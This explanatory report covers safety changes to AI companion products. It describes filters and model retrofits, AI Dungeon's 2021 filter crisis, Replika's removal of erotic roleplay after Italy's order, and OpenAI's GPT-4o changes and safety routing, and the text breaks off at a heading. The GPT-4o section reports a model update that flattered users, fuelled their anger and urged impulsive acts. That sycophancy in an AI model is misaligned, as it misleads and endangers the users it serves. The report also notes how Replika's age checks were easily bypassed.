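# Safety changes to AI companion and character products already in use, and their unintended effects

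## How a companion product is built and where a safeguard can be added later

A companion product is an AI service that people use for roleplay or an ongoing relationship with a character. Some companies build these services on purpose. Replika gives each user one artificial friend or partner, while Character.AI hosts millions of characters written by its users. Other services, above all OpenAI's general-purpose assistant ChatGPT, have become companions because people use them that way. The persona is the character a user meets, including its name, memory and way of responding.

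Definitions of AI companions differ mainly in breadth. *Me, myself and AI* (Autonomy, 2025), a British study of young users, describes them as digital personas that simulate a social relationship, often with a customisable personality and long-term memory. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) includes any application that "prompts users to engage with the system in an emotionally meaningful way", which also covers general assistants.

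Companies have often changed companion products for safety reasons after release, by adding filters, removing features, replacing models or barring minors. A safeguard added to a product already in use is a retrofit. Its effect on users depends a good deal on which part of the product the company changes and how much their relationship with the companion relied on that part.

### Who uses companion products

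Estimates of use vary widely with the question asked. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026, found that about half used chatbots. Four percent used them for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice (one in five among adults under 30). Three percent used Character.AI.

A May 2026 survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), gives a far larger number, classing 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users". But the centre counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Only a fifth of the group had turned to AI when lonely, or about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure. Nine percent of the group had used it for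 romantic chat.

Teenagers are heavier users. Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 and found that 64% used chatbots. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reported from the same data that 9% used Character.AI, and that the share was twice as high in households earning under $75,000 a year (14%) as in richer ones (7%). Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 16% of teenagers had used a chatbot for casual conversation. In Britain, Autonomy found that four in five people aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion at least once, and that roughly half of them were regular users. Age alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap with the American figures, and some of it probably comes from a looser idea of what counts as a companion.

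Qian and colleagues estimate that 110 platforms received between 1.1 and 2.2 billion web visits a month worldwide in early 2025. The range is wide because nobody outside the companies knows how much people use general assistants for companionship; estimates run from 3.4% to 39.8% of use. Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) report in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* that Character.AI alone has more than 20 million monthly users. Half of the 4,172 members they studied on the company's official Discord server, a chat forum for its keenest users, were between 13 and 17.

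### One message through the layers

Suppose a woman opens an app and writes "I missed you today" to a character she has talked to for a year. Her message passes through up to six layers before a reply reaches her screen. Products differ in the details, but the layers typically come in the following order.

The first layer is the account, where a safeguard can act before the user types anything. Age assurance is any method of estimating or checking a user's age, from a stated birth date to an identity document. Most companion products have used weak methods. Qian and colleagues examined the policies of 16 popular platforms and judged age verification weak at 15 of them; elsewhere in the market, users only had to press a button. A company can change its age rule in a day, but a check that teenagers cannot easily evade takes longer to set up. Either change affects which version of the product,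 if any, a person can use, but leaves the model unchanged. Character.AI, for example, restricted the chat styles available to users aged 16 to 18 and later barred minors from open-ended chat, which is free conversation with a character rather than fixed stories or menus.

The next component is the input filter, usually a classifier, which is a model that estimates how likely a text is to belong to a forbidden category, such as sexual content involving a minor. Character.AI's Kaiju models can include such a classifier as an option, according to a summary on the news pages of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Engineers can adjust a filter's trigger threshold within hours. Adding a new category takes longer because someone has to collect examples and test the classifier on them.

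A message over the filter's threshold may trigger a refusal or a helpline number. It may also go to a different model from the one the user chose, which is called safety routing. OpenAI introduced safety routing in ChatGPT for certain sensitive conversations, and *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 30 changes catalogued across 19 companion platforms. Neither a refusal nor a reroute changes the original model's tendencies. The usual drawback of a filter is the false positive, a harmless message treated as forbidden. Filters are especially likely to make this mistake with fiction. Blake and colleagues point to an analysis by the AI company Anthropic in which classifiers frequently labelled Dungeons & Dragons roleplay as harmful.

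If the message passes, the company's software assembles a prompt, the full text to which the language model will respond, which includes the persona description. At Character.AI, the creator of a character supplies a name, a description, a definition and a greeting, which work as instructions to the model. Chaiverse's *Prompt Guiding Explained* describes a similar format for the rival app Chai, with a name, a personality and an example conversation. A company can delete a persona or add its own instruction to every prompt, such as one to avoid romantic scenes with users under 18. The instruction takes effect with the next message and changes how the model responds, even in situations that no filter lists, but only while it remains in the prompt. A character definition that conflicts with the instruction can weaken it.

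Memory also enters through the prompt. The model retains nothing between messages, so the software has to insert the shared past each time. Groeneveld's *在 Character.AI 的提示词设计*, a Chinese translation of a Character.AI engineering post, lists pinned memories, the user's adopted persona and the whole conversation history among the ingredients. AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* notes that Character.AI has since added Lorebook, which lets creators attach background knowledge that carries across chats. The company can shorten or erase any of this immediately, without banning any content or changing the model, but the character may then no longer know the story so far. Memory can also weaken a safeguard elsewhere, because a year of affectionate messages in the prompt gives the model a pattern to continue.

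The language model then produces a reply. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and every character uses the same weights. Chai's documentation calls the model the "engine" behind some five million characters. Companies can change the weights through further training that builds traits, values and manner into the model. Lambert (2026), in a course on training language models, calls this character training and says it creates "a stable base persona underneath every conversation". Lambert adds that public research had hardly explored the method by mid-2026, which makes the side effects of such a change hard to foresee.

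Developers can change what a model tends to do by replacing or retraining it. Switching users to an existing model takes minutes, while retraining one usually takes weeks and a lot of computing power. In March 2026, Chai AI (2026) announced a cluster of more than 5,000 processors for this kind of research, with safety as a stated aim. The source is a press release, so it is better evidence of the company's intentions than of results.

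The last layer is the output filter, a classifier that scores the finished reply before the user sees it. The company can then withhold the reply or have the model write another. It can adjust this filter as quickly as the input filter, but this filter also only blocks. The model has already written the forbidden reply and may well write it again when the conversation returns to the same point.

### Blocking an output and changing a disposition

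A model's disposition is what it tends to produce in a given situation. The age check and the two filters work from outside the model, so they block some of its outputs from reaching the user but leave its dispositions in place. Further training changes those dispositions, and replacing the model substitutes another set. Instructions and memories in the prompt fall in between because they shift the model's behaviour for one conversation and stop affecting it when the company removes them.

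A company under pressure can switch on a filter the same day, limit it to one country or age group, and switch it off again if it misfires. But the filter has to detect each harmful exchange separately, and a harm that builds up over months, such as growing dependence on the persona, may include no single message that crosses a threshold. Training the model can in principle address that sort of pattern. However, the same weights produce both the comforting friend and the villain in a user's horror story, so a correction meant for the friend can make the villain bland.

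### Where the pressure comes from

Many products reached the market with weak safeguards. Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, tested 16 platforms with 5,000 questions in 16 safety categories and found "a critical safety deficit". Most of the pressure to correct this has come from outside the companies. Half of the 30 changes catalogued by Do and colleagues were made for safety or regulatory reasons, a category that also covers rules set by other companies.

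Regulators are the most obvious source of safety changes. Replika removed erotic roleplay (ERP), meaning sexual or romantic text exchanges with a persona, in February 2023 under regulatory pressure. In Australia, codes on age-restricted material took effect on 9 March 2026. Radina (2026) reports that eSafety, the online safety regulator, is monitoring whether AI companions comply with requirements on age assurance and moderation.

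Lawsuits after deaths have added to this pressure. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reports that Character.AI imposed its age restrictions after several suits, including one, since settled, from the mother of a 14-year-old who took his own life.

App stores control a channel that many companies need. Apple's App Store removed the iOS app of SpicyChat, a character chatbot service, and the copies already on people's phones later stopped working, so users had to move to the website. Suppliers have power over the model, since many small companies rent one from a larger developer. Janitor AI, another roleplay service, lost access to an outside model because of the supplier's terms. Owners of copyrighted characters can also have a persona taken down. Character.AI deleted some personas after intellectual-property claims. All three cases come from Do and colleagues.

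Which layer changes often depends on where the pressure comes from. A copyright claim affects the persona description, a supplier's terms affect the model, and a law on minors affects the age check first. Motives are harder to separate. Do and colleagues classify Character.AI's restrictions on minors as the platform's own safety judgement, but they also report that the under-18 ban followed intense legal and regulatory pressure. Both descriptions can be true if a company expects to lose in court.

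### Why a persona changes the problem

When a company changes a companion product's behaviour, it may be changing what the user values about the product, whereas few customers notice when a bank closes a security hole in its app. Do and colleagues make the same point about model updates, which are routine in other software. In a companion, the model's behaviour is part of how users recognise the character. Some users have also helped to make that character. Blake and colleagues found that 59% of the Discord members they studied had created their own characters, and 16% of the group in the Elon University survey had customised their chatbot's personality.

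Most people who use AI in these ways would take a change calmly. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, 53% of companion users did not consider their chatbot a friend, and 36% would not miss talking to it about personal matters at all. But 24% would miss it a lot. They make up roughly one in fifteen adult internet users in the United States, and a retrofit can be a loss for them.

Two terms describe what users may lose when a companion changes. Relational discontinuity is the removal or tight restriction of something a user needed to carry on the relationship. Researchers judge it from the change itself, not from users' reactions. Do and colleagues found it in 22 of their 30 cases. These included all five restrictions on what users could say or roleplay, even though the service stayed available each time. They did not include either of the two removals from app stores, because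 users could still reach the same companion through another channel. Identity discontinuity is a user's perception that the persona is no longer the same one after a change.

When Character.AI introduced a new model called PipSqueak 2, it kept every character and form of interaction, so researchers rated relational discontinuity as low. Users still complained that characters had become repetitive and no longer matched their earlier personalities. A company that checks only whether its features still work would miss this kind of problem.

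The catalogue cannot show how often such changes upset people because, apart from shutdowns and complete losses of access, it includes only cases that provoked a documented negative reaction. Some users who object leave for another service, which is called migration. Companies can offer transition support, meaning practical help such as an export of old chats, temporary access to the previous version or a refund.

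## Filters and removed features: AI Dungeon and Replika

A filter is usually the quickest safeguard to add, and a company can widen it until it removes a whole feature. In 2021, the text adventure game AI Dungeon introduced a filter against sexual content involving children, which also blocked a lot of innocent fiction. In 2023, by contrast, the company behind Replika set out to block erotic roleplay (ERP) between customers and their companions, so even a perfectly accurate filter would have taken away something people valued.

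### Why a filter blocks harmless messages

Developers train a filter's classifier on examples of forbidden and permitted text, and it learns which words and phrases tend to appear in each. But harmless and forbidden messages share much of their vocabulary. A story about a mother putting her children to bed uses many of the same words as a story about abuse. The classifier therefore scores some harmless messages higher than some forbidden ones, and no threshold can separate the two groups completely.

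The share of blocks that are mistakes also rises as forbidden messages become rarer. In an invented example, 1% of messages are forbidden, and the filter catches 95% of them but wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 messages, it blocks 95 of the 100 forbidden ones and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. About two out of three blocks are therefore mistakes, even though the filter classifies about 98% of all messages correctly. If only one message in 1,000 were forbidden, the same filter would make about 20 wrong blocks for every right one.

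Each harmless message has a 98% chance of getting through, so the chance that 50 of them all get through is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. An attached user could easily send 50 harmless messages in an evening, and would then have about a 64% chance of at least one wrong block.

This calculation unrealistically assumes that errors are independent. A phrase that triggers the filter once will probably trigger it again, so real errors are concentrated among users whose stories contain such phrases. Fewer than 64% of users might ever see a wrong block, but some of them would see one every night.

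The company can raise the threshold. Suppose the filter then wrongly blocks only 0.5% of harmless messages but catches 80% of forbidden ones. Wrong blocks fall from 198 to about 50, and the chance that a user who sends 50 messages is wrongly blocked at least once falls to 22%. However, 20 forbidden messages get through instead of five. For sexual content involving children, most companies would rather accept the wrong blocks.

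AI Dungeon has tried two responses to blocked text, writing a different reply without telling the user and suspending the account. The harm from a wrong block depends on which one follows. The user may never notice a replaced reply, but a suspension over one misjudged sentence can end a story of many months.

### AI Dungeon and its supplier

AI Dungeon lets a player type any action, and a language model continues the story. Nick Walton built the first version as a student at a programming contest in 2019 (50 Years of Text Games, *2019*), and the game had passed a million players by February 2020. Some people used it as a companion, though Walton's company, Latitude, did not sell it as one. CoreWeave, a cloud computing firm that supplied a rival service, wrote that for many players the characters "become almost like family". One player interviewed in Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In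 Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* had come to the game from Replika.

Sex was a large part of AI Dungeon's appeal. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), a player who discovered a security flaw analysed 188,000 adventures and found that 31% contained words suggesting explicit content. From mid-2020 the game's best model was OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI required most of its customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude, the game's developer.

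Latitude had tried its own simple word filters. Some players thought an optional "safe mode" improved the erotic writing, because the model turned to euphemism. Another filter, which Latitude soon dropped, replaced the word "rape" with "respect".

OpenAI and Latitude give different accounts of how the 2021 crisis began. OpenAI told Wired that a new monitoring system had revealed players generating stories about sexual encounters with children, and that it asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude's later account, AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, says the company learned that players were publishing such stories and raised the matter with OpenAI itself. In both accounts, OpenAI, then Latitude's only supplier of language models, set the terms. Latitude could build its own filter in a very short time or adopt OpenAI's, which would also have blocked sex between adults and fantasy violence.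 Latitude agreed with the ban on child sexual content, but it rushed because it feared that OpenAI would cut it off.

Latitude switched on a test version of the filter on 26 April 2021 without telling players. Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* reports that players saw an error message saying that the AI did not know what to say. Latitude explained the change on 27 April, after a day of speculation about censorship.

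The filter became notorious for false positives. Players got a warning for mentioning an "8-year-old laptop". One player told Vice that the filter had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after a swear word appeared. The same player, writing as a mother, could not hug her children goodbye before work. One would expect these mistakes from a filter that reacts to ages, children and strong language mostly regardless of context. The filter also missed some stories it should have caught, so Latitude could not have fixed it just by changing the threshold.

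#### Bans for text that players had not written

At first the software could also ban accounts automatically, and Latitude admits that it banned some players by mistake. Worse, the model could add forbidden content to a player's story unprompted, and some players lost their accounts over passages it had written. It could do this because it had been trained on unsafe material. Players discovered some of this material in the stories Latitude had used to fine-tune the model (train it further for the game). Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, but then found that OpenAI's underlying model had learned from unsafe data too.

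The filter did not change what the model tended to write, so the model kept producing the forbidden text. Under the rules, each instance counted as evidence against the user.

#### Staff who read private stories

Latitude needed employees to read private fiction that its filter had blocked to check whether the filter was making mistakes. The company told players that a reviewer would stop reading if a flag looked wrong, but might go on to the user's other stories if it looked right. Walton said that staff looked at stories only in "very few cases".

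Many players had written things they would not have shown anyone. One was a survivor of childhood sexual abuse who used the game to work through the experience in scenes that could be paused or edited. Although the filter was meant to oppose such abuse, this player told Vice that the change was like "suddenly revealing there was a hidden camera in the bedroom".

The fear of leaks soon proved reasonable. On 27 May 2021 Latitude learned that about 100 passages from players' stories had appeared on the message board 4chan. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor labelling text for OpenAI to help it detect sexual content involving children. Latitude had not known that OpenAI was sharing its players' stories for this purpose. Latitude ended its own manual review that August.

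#### The rival and the repair

The game's rating in Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6 within weeks. Players were deliberately posting bad reviews, so the drop is a better measure of their anger than of how many had encountered the filter.

Some AI Dungeon users also had an alternative in NovelAI, which a group of enthusiasts launched in late April 2021. It used openly available models that OpenAI did not control and promised to encrypt stories. The *Utah Business* reporter watched its Discord server grow from nothing to more than 6,000 members in a few days, before the product had even an early test version. Within about three months it had 40,000 registered users and more than 10,000 subscribers, according to CoreWeave, which was advertising its own part in that growth. NovelAI also let people load their old AI Dungeon files and continue with the same characters. The timing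 and the promise of privacy suggest that many of these users left AI Dungeon because of the filter, though not all did.

Latitude made the first of two repairs in August 2021. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, it agreed with OpenAI that Latitude's own models would answer messages that set off OpenAI's filter, so those messages would no longer stop the game. OpenAI no longer had to process the content it objected to, and players who triggered the filter by accident could continue, though a different model wrote the next passage.

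The company later stopped policing private play. AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?* describes the newer system. Nobody reviews private stories, and players face no penalty when the AI reaches a limit. The filter looks only for content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. The software generates several possible replies to each message, and if one fails the filter, the player receives another. In the rare case that none passes, the player sees a message explaining what happened and suggesting ways to continue.

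This design limits the harm done when the filter is wrong. If a filter wrongly rejected 2% of harmless replies, and did so independently, it would reject three harmless candidates in a row only about once in 125,000 times. Candidates written for the same scene tend to resemble each other, so the real gain is smaller. By Latitude's own account, players now rarely have trouble with its filters. The new system also ends the wrongful bans and the reading of players' stories, which players had most reason to resent.

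### What Italy ordered Replika to do

Replika's crisis began on 2 February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order against Luka, the San Francisco company that runs Replika. The order (Garante privacy, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*, 2023) required Luka to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy, which meant closing the chatbot to them. It took effect as soon as Luka received it, and Luka had 20 days to report what it was doing to comply. *Why Replika chatbot stopped flirting with users*, a news summary, wrongly treats the end of that period as the deadline for stopping the processing.

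The authority's main concern was children. Replika asked new users for their name, email address and gender, but not their age. The chatbot carried on even when users said they were minors, and it gave replies that the authority considered plainly unsuitable. App store reviewers complained of sexually inappropriate content. The authority also worried about emotionally fragile adults, because Luka promoted Replika as a way to improve mood and calm anxiety. Its remaining legal objections were that Luka's privacy policy did not explain how it used children's data, and that children in Italy cannot enter into the kind of contract that might have justified that use.

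Sexual content was one of the reasons for the order, but the order did not require Luka to remove it and applied only to users in Italy. The authority extended the restriction to all users there because Luka could not tell which of them were children.

Luka complied by blocking the Replika app and website in Italy. The order did not cover American adults who had paid for a romantic companion.

### Why Luka removed erotic roleplay everywhere

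Within days, users around the world found that their companions no longer responded to sexual advances. Luka had given no warning. About a week later, the administrator of a Facebook group for Replika users announced that the company had confirmed the end of erotic chat, and some paying customers reported receiving refunds.

Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's chief executive, gave safety as the reason. The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats* quotes Kuyda as saying that more powerful models had made it hard to offer an unfiltered experience that was also "really safe for everyone". Kuyda thought that somebody might solve the problem one day but that Luka could not do so yet. On this account, the removal was a product decision that would have made sense even without a regulator.

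The Italian order probably still had much to do with the removal, which followed within days. In a letter to the authority of 31 March 2023, summarised in Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), Luka listed its limits on sexual content among the steps it had taken in response, alongside the block in Italy and new age checks. Luka therefore chose to ban the feature worldwide as one of its responses to the regulator's pressure.

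Luka had narrower options. The block in Italy shows that it could treat countries differently, and it could have added an age check, the lack of which was the fault the authority had described most fully. Going further was defensible, because a weak age check lets some children through, and they are safer if the persona will not engage in sexual talk. But Luka told the authority that it kept all adult content behind a paywall, out of reach of minors. If that was true, the people who lost ERP were overwhelmingly paying adults.

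Those customers also had reason to feel cheated. Users collected Replika advertisements that had promoted flirting and roleplay. Silicon UK's *Italian Regulator Bans AI Chatbot Replika Over Data Concerns* lists sexting among the features of the paid subscription at the time of the Italian order. Luka therefore removed a feature that it had sold to these customers. By contrast, no one had promised AI Dungeon's players the content that OpenAI wanted blocked.

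### What users said had changed

The new Replika often answered sexual messages with a stock reply, such as "let's change the subject", which is quoted in Vice's *'It's Hurting Like Hell'*. *Replika your money or your wife* (giovanh, 2023), a critical blog post, describes scripted text replacing the companion's own words, whether the user or the companion had raised the subject. That suggests filters on both the incoming message and the outgoing reply. It would also explain why the experience was so disconcerting, since the model still tended to start affectionate exchanges and the companion could then reject the user in scripted text that didn't sound like it.

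Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker, designed a companion called Lily Rose after temporarily closing his business during the pandemic. *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023) describes how their three-year relationship began as friendship and moved quickly to romance and then to erotic roleplay. Lily Rose had sent him messages such as "I kiss you passionately", but after the change she began to rebuff him.

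Users complained about more than the loss of sexual content. Some told Vice that their companions no longer seemed to remember who they were. One compared the change to "losing a best friend", and moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide hotlines. A user quoted in PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* mourned "a loving companion who was happy and excited". Others in the article described their simulated sexual relationships as lifelines for their mental health. Removing ERP thus disrupted users' relationships with their companions, and many users felt that the companion was no longer the same one they had known.

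A ban on sexual content might change a persona's character more widely for several reasons, the simplest of which is false positives. Partners use affectionate language in all sorts of conversations, so a filter strict enough to catch every sexual message will also catch some that are only affectionate. giovanh argues that Replika's filters blocked plenty of entirely non-sexual talk, but the post relies on users' complaints and doesn't include a count.

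Luka may also have changed the model. In May 2023 it told the Italian authority that it had developed filters for keywords, phrases and patterns, and had also trained its models to prevent inappropriate content from emerging and escalating. Such training can alter a persona's manner even when no filter is triggered. Luka did not say in its letter when it had done the training, so the letter does not show how much of the February change was due to it.

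Users' reactions could also explain part of the change. Language models already produced forgetful, flat replies before February 2023. Someone who has just been rejected without explanation is more likely to notice the next lapse and read it as coldness.

The reports are not enough to determine how much each of these contributed, because they come from users who were upset enough to post on a forum or talk to a journalist, and nobody compared the same companions' ordinary conversations before and after the change. They do show that users noticed a difference outside sexual talk and that Luka had not explained it to them.

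### The return for earlier customers

On Friday 24 March 2023, about seven weeks after the Italian order, Kuyda announced that Luka was restoring ERP for some users. Removing it had "devastated" many of them, according to Inquirer's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* (2023). People who had signed up after 1 February would not get the option. Luka planned to work with psychologists and relationship experts to develop a separate app for romantic relationships, intended for these users and others.

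Butterworth tried it at once and told Tong that Lily Rose was enthusiastic again. "Oh, it feels wonderful to have her back," he said. But even with the feature back, he now worried that the developers would forget her and let her become an obsolete model.

The cut-off let Luka give existing customers back what they had lost while keeping new customers from forming the same attachment to a feature it no longer wanted to offer. But a sign-up date is a poor way to protect children. Luka chose the day before the Italian order, when, according to the authority's findings, Replika had no working age check, so Luka had never verified the ages of the earlier customers. The paywall and the age questions that Luka added later would have excluded some minors. Mozilla Foundation's *Replika*, a consumer privacy review, noted that the app had since at least started asking users whether they were over 18.

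### What the authority decided later

The Garante never made the removal of ERP a condition for letting Replika back into Italy. On 22 June 2023 it agreed to suspend its order if Luka did six things. Luka had to

- show Italian users an updated privacy policy before they registered;
- put an age gate on every registration page;
- add a cooling-off period, so that a minor who had been refused could not immediately try another birth date;
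- give users an easy way to exercise their data rights, such as deletion;
- submit a plan for keeping out under-18s, possibly with software that looked for signs of age in their language;
- submit a plan for letting users report inappropriate replies.

Luka had already offered more than this. A week earlier, after a hearing with the authority at the end of May, it had promised Italians a free version and a paid version with romantic content but no sexual content. The payment card would serve as a further check on age. Italian adults were therefore to lose sexual roleplay because of Luka's promise, which was not among the authority's conditions. The company may well have judged that making it would help its case.

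In its final decision, on 10 April 2025, the authority found that in February 2023 Luka had failed to identify a legal basis for its various uses of personal data, had informed users inadequately, and had no system for checking age. Luka had claimed that its mobile app contained an age gate even before the order, but it did not respond when the authority formally notified it in 2024 of the alleged breaches. Garante privacy's press release *AI* gives the fine as €5 million and announces a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model behind Replika.

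The age checks that Luka had added since 2023 were still easy to get around. Users could register with a false birth date and later enter the real one in their profile, with no consequences. The 24-hour cooling-off period failed if they browsed in private mode and typed a different email address, even one that did not exist. The software asked users to confirm their age only after they said unambiguously that they were under 18. More than two years after taking ERP away from adults, Luka had not properly fixed the problem that prompted the order. The authority gave the company 30 days to correct the faults in its age checks.

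Luka appealed, and the case was still pending when the Garante announced the fine in May 2025. The outcome could depend on jurisdiction. Luka had argued that it had an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have put the Dutch regulator in charge. The Garante rejected that claim for lack of evidence. In March 2026 a Rome court annulled the Garante's order against OpenAI on jurisdictional grounds, without examining the alleged breaches, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains. The facts of the two cases differ, so the OpenAI judgment does not show what will happen to Luka's fine.

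The authority has since taken a similar approach to Character.AI. It fined the company €158,000 in July 2026, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported in *AI*. The authority cited poor information for users, late paperwork, and weaknesses in age checks and the protection of minors.

The 2025 decision records the policy on adult content in Replika that Luka had described two years earlier. Outside Italy, customers who were active on 1 February 2023 kept access to sexual conversations, while newer users could pay for romantic content but could not have sexually explicit chats. In its own technical checks in 2025, the authority examined age and privacy but did not test whether Luka still enforced this policy, so it is uncertain whether the policy remains in force in late 2026.

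## Replacing or rerouting the model behind a persona

Switching the language model that writes a companion's replies can change the companion, even if the company leaves its filters and features alone. OpenAI switched models in ChatGPT several times in 2025 and 2026. For safety reasons, it withdrew an overly flattering version of its model GPT-4o and sent sensitive messages to a different model from the one the user had chosen. It also removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, and retired it for good six months later, but those were product decisions.

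### Why a new model gives a different character

A language model estimates how likely each possible next word is, based on a prompt that includes the persona description and the chat history. It picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the text and repeats. A new model has different weights, so it makes different estimates from the same prompt.

Small differences add up because each word influences the ones after it. If a new model would pick the same next word as the old one 95% of the time, it would have about an 8% chance (0.95^50) of writing an identical 50-word reply. Many of the other replies might still suit the character, depending on how much its description specifies. "Warm, teasing and loyal" doesn't specify what the character does when the user is upset, for example, and the model fills gaps like this with behavior it learned in training.

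OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how training shapes ChatGPT's behavior. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of ideal responses. The model then writes its own responses, and OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, which measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. Further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The model's behavior therefore depends on which signals OpenAI uses and how much weight it gives each one.

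The chat history can hide a change of model at first, because it contains the old model's replies and the new model can imitate them. But the new model's replies are added to the history too, so the old model's replies gradually make up a smaller share of it.

Users may notice the difference in tone, memory, initiative or refusals. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes one person who described GPT-5 as "ignoring user emotions". Memory can seem worse even if the software inserts the same stored facts, because the new model may not mention them when the old one would have. A character with less initiative asks fewer questions and waits for the user to move the story along. Each model is trained to refuse different things, so the new one may suddenly refuse to continue a scene that a user has played for months. For some people, these differences add up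 to a different person, as for the user who wrote of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

### The flattering update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days from May 2024, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in its first year.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released another update to GPT-4o. The *Model Release Notes* promised "subtle changes" that would make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Instead, it became noticeably sycophantic (excessively flattering or agreeable). It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

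OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause this, though each had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so the signal probably encouraged agreement. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Retraining can change behaviour unintentionally, and here it did so in a product with 500 million weekly users.

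Before the launch, a few of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, so OpenAI released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". None of the automated tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, and the trial users' approval was poor evidence because approval was also the signal that had helped to cause the problem.

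By Sunday 27 April the fault was clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, its standing instructions to the model, and this quickly reduced the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version as a safety measure, citing concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. The withdrawal was about as easy as such a measure can be, because that version had lasted only a few days and users got back a character they already knew. OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block future launches, and to announce even subtle changes.

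### The removal of GPT-4o in August 2025

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and four other models for most users. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) described the new product as "one unified system". People would no longer have to choose a model. A router would examine each request and send most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. The founder of an AI company told Fortune (2025) that systems combining several models had existed since around 2018.

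After users protested, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days as an option for paying customers. It also let people choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes for GPT-5 (The Decoder, *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*). OpenAI later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to a new model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

GPT-5 was safer in some respects, which makes it easy to mistake the August removal for a safeguard. OpenAI had trained it to be less agreeable, and on prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. The company admitted that such reductions can make users less satisfied. Nearly three weeks after the launch, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reported that GPT-5 gave undesirable responses in mental health emergencies more than 25% less often than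 GPT-4o. It also reported progress on unhealthy emotional reliance.

These figures describe the new model and do not show that OpenAI removed the old one to protect anyone. OpenAI gave no such reason in its launch announcement. It also removed other models, including GPT-4.1, which specialized in coding, and soon sold access to GPT-4o again. Do and colleagues classify what changed in a companion separately from why it changed, which helps to avoid assuming a protective motive. For users who had lost a companion, though, the reason made little difference to how the new character responded.

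### How safety routing works

In its August post on mental health, OpenAI also said that its existing safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could deteriorate in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide but, after many more messages, give an answer that violated OpenAI's rules. This is a particular problem for companions, whose users may continue the same conversation for months. OpenAI referred in the post to "recent heartbreaking cases" of people who had used ChatGPT in acute crises.

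A week later, on 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced safety routing. The system checks messages for signs of acute distress, and initially sent those it flagged to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and been harder to manipulate.

Users noticed the model switching before OpenAI explained it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to "strong reactions" in a late September statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. Turley said that OpenAI had started testing a system that temporarily switched models for individual messages. ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked, but otherwise users had to infer it from the reply.

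Turley also described the trigger more broadly than OpenAI had earlier in the month. His description covered "sensitive and emotional topics", which could include a bereavement or an argument with a parent as well as a crisis.

On 3 October, OpenAI changed which model answered sensitive messages. It had trained GPT-5 Instant, the fast version of GPT-5, to recognise distress and respond better, and reported that it now handled these messages as well as GPT-5 Thinking. Sensitive messages from people using GPT-5's automatic mode or a model without reasoning would go to GPT-5 Instant, which could answer sooner. People already using GPT-5 Instant would therefore keep the same model throughout, but those who had deliberately gone back to GPT-4o would still be switched to a model that sounded different.

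In December 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced that ChatGPT would no longer automatically switch people on the free and cheapest plans to a reasoning model for hard questions. This change is easy to confuse with the end of safety routing, but the announcement did not mention sensitive questions.

### What OpenAI measured

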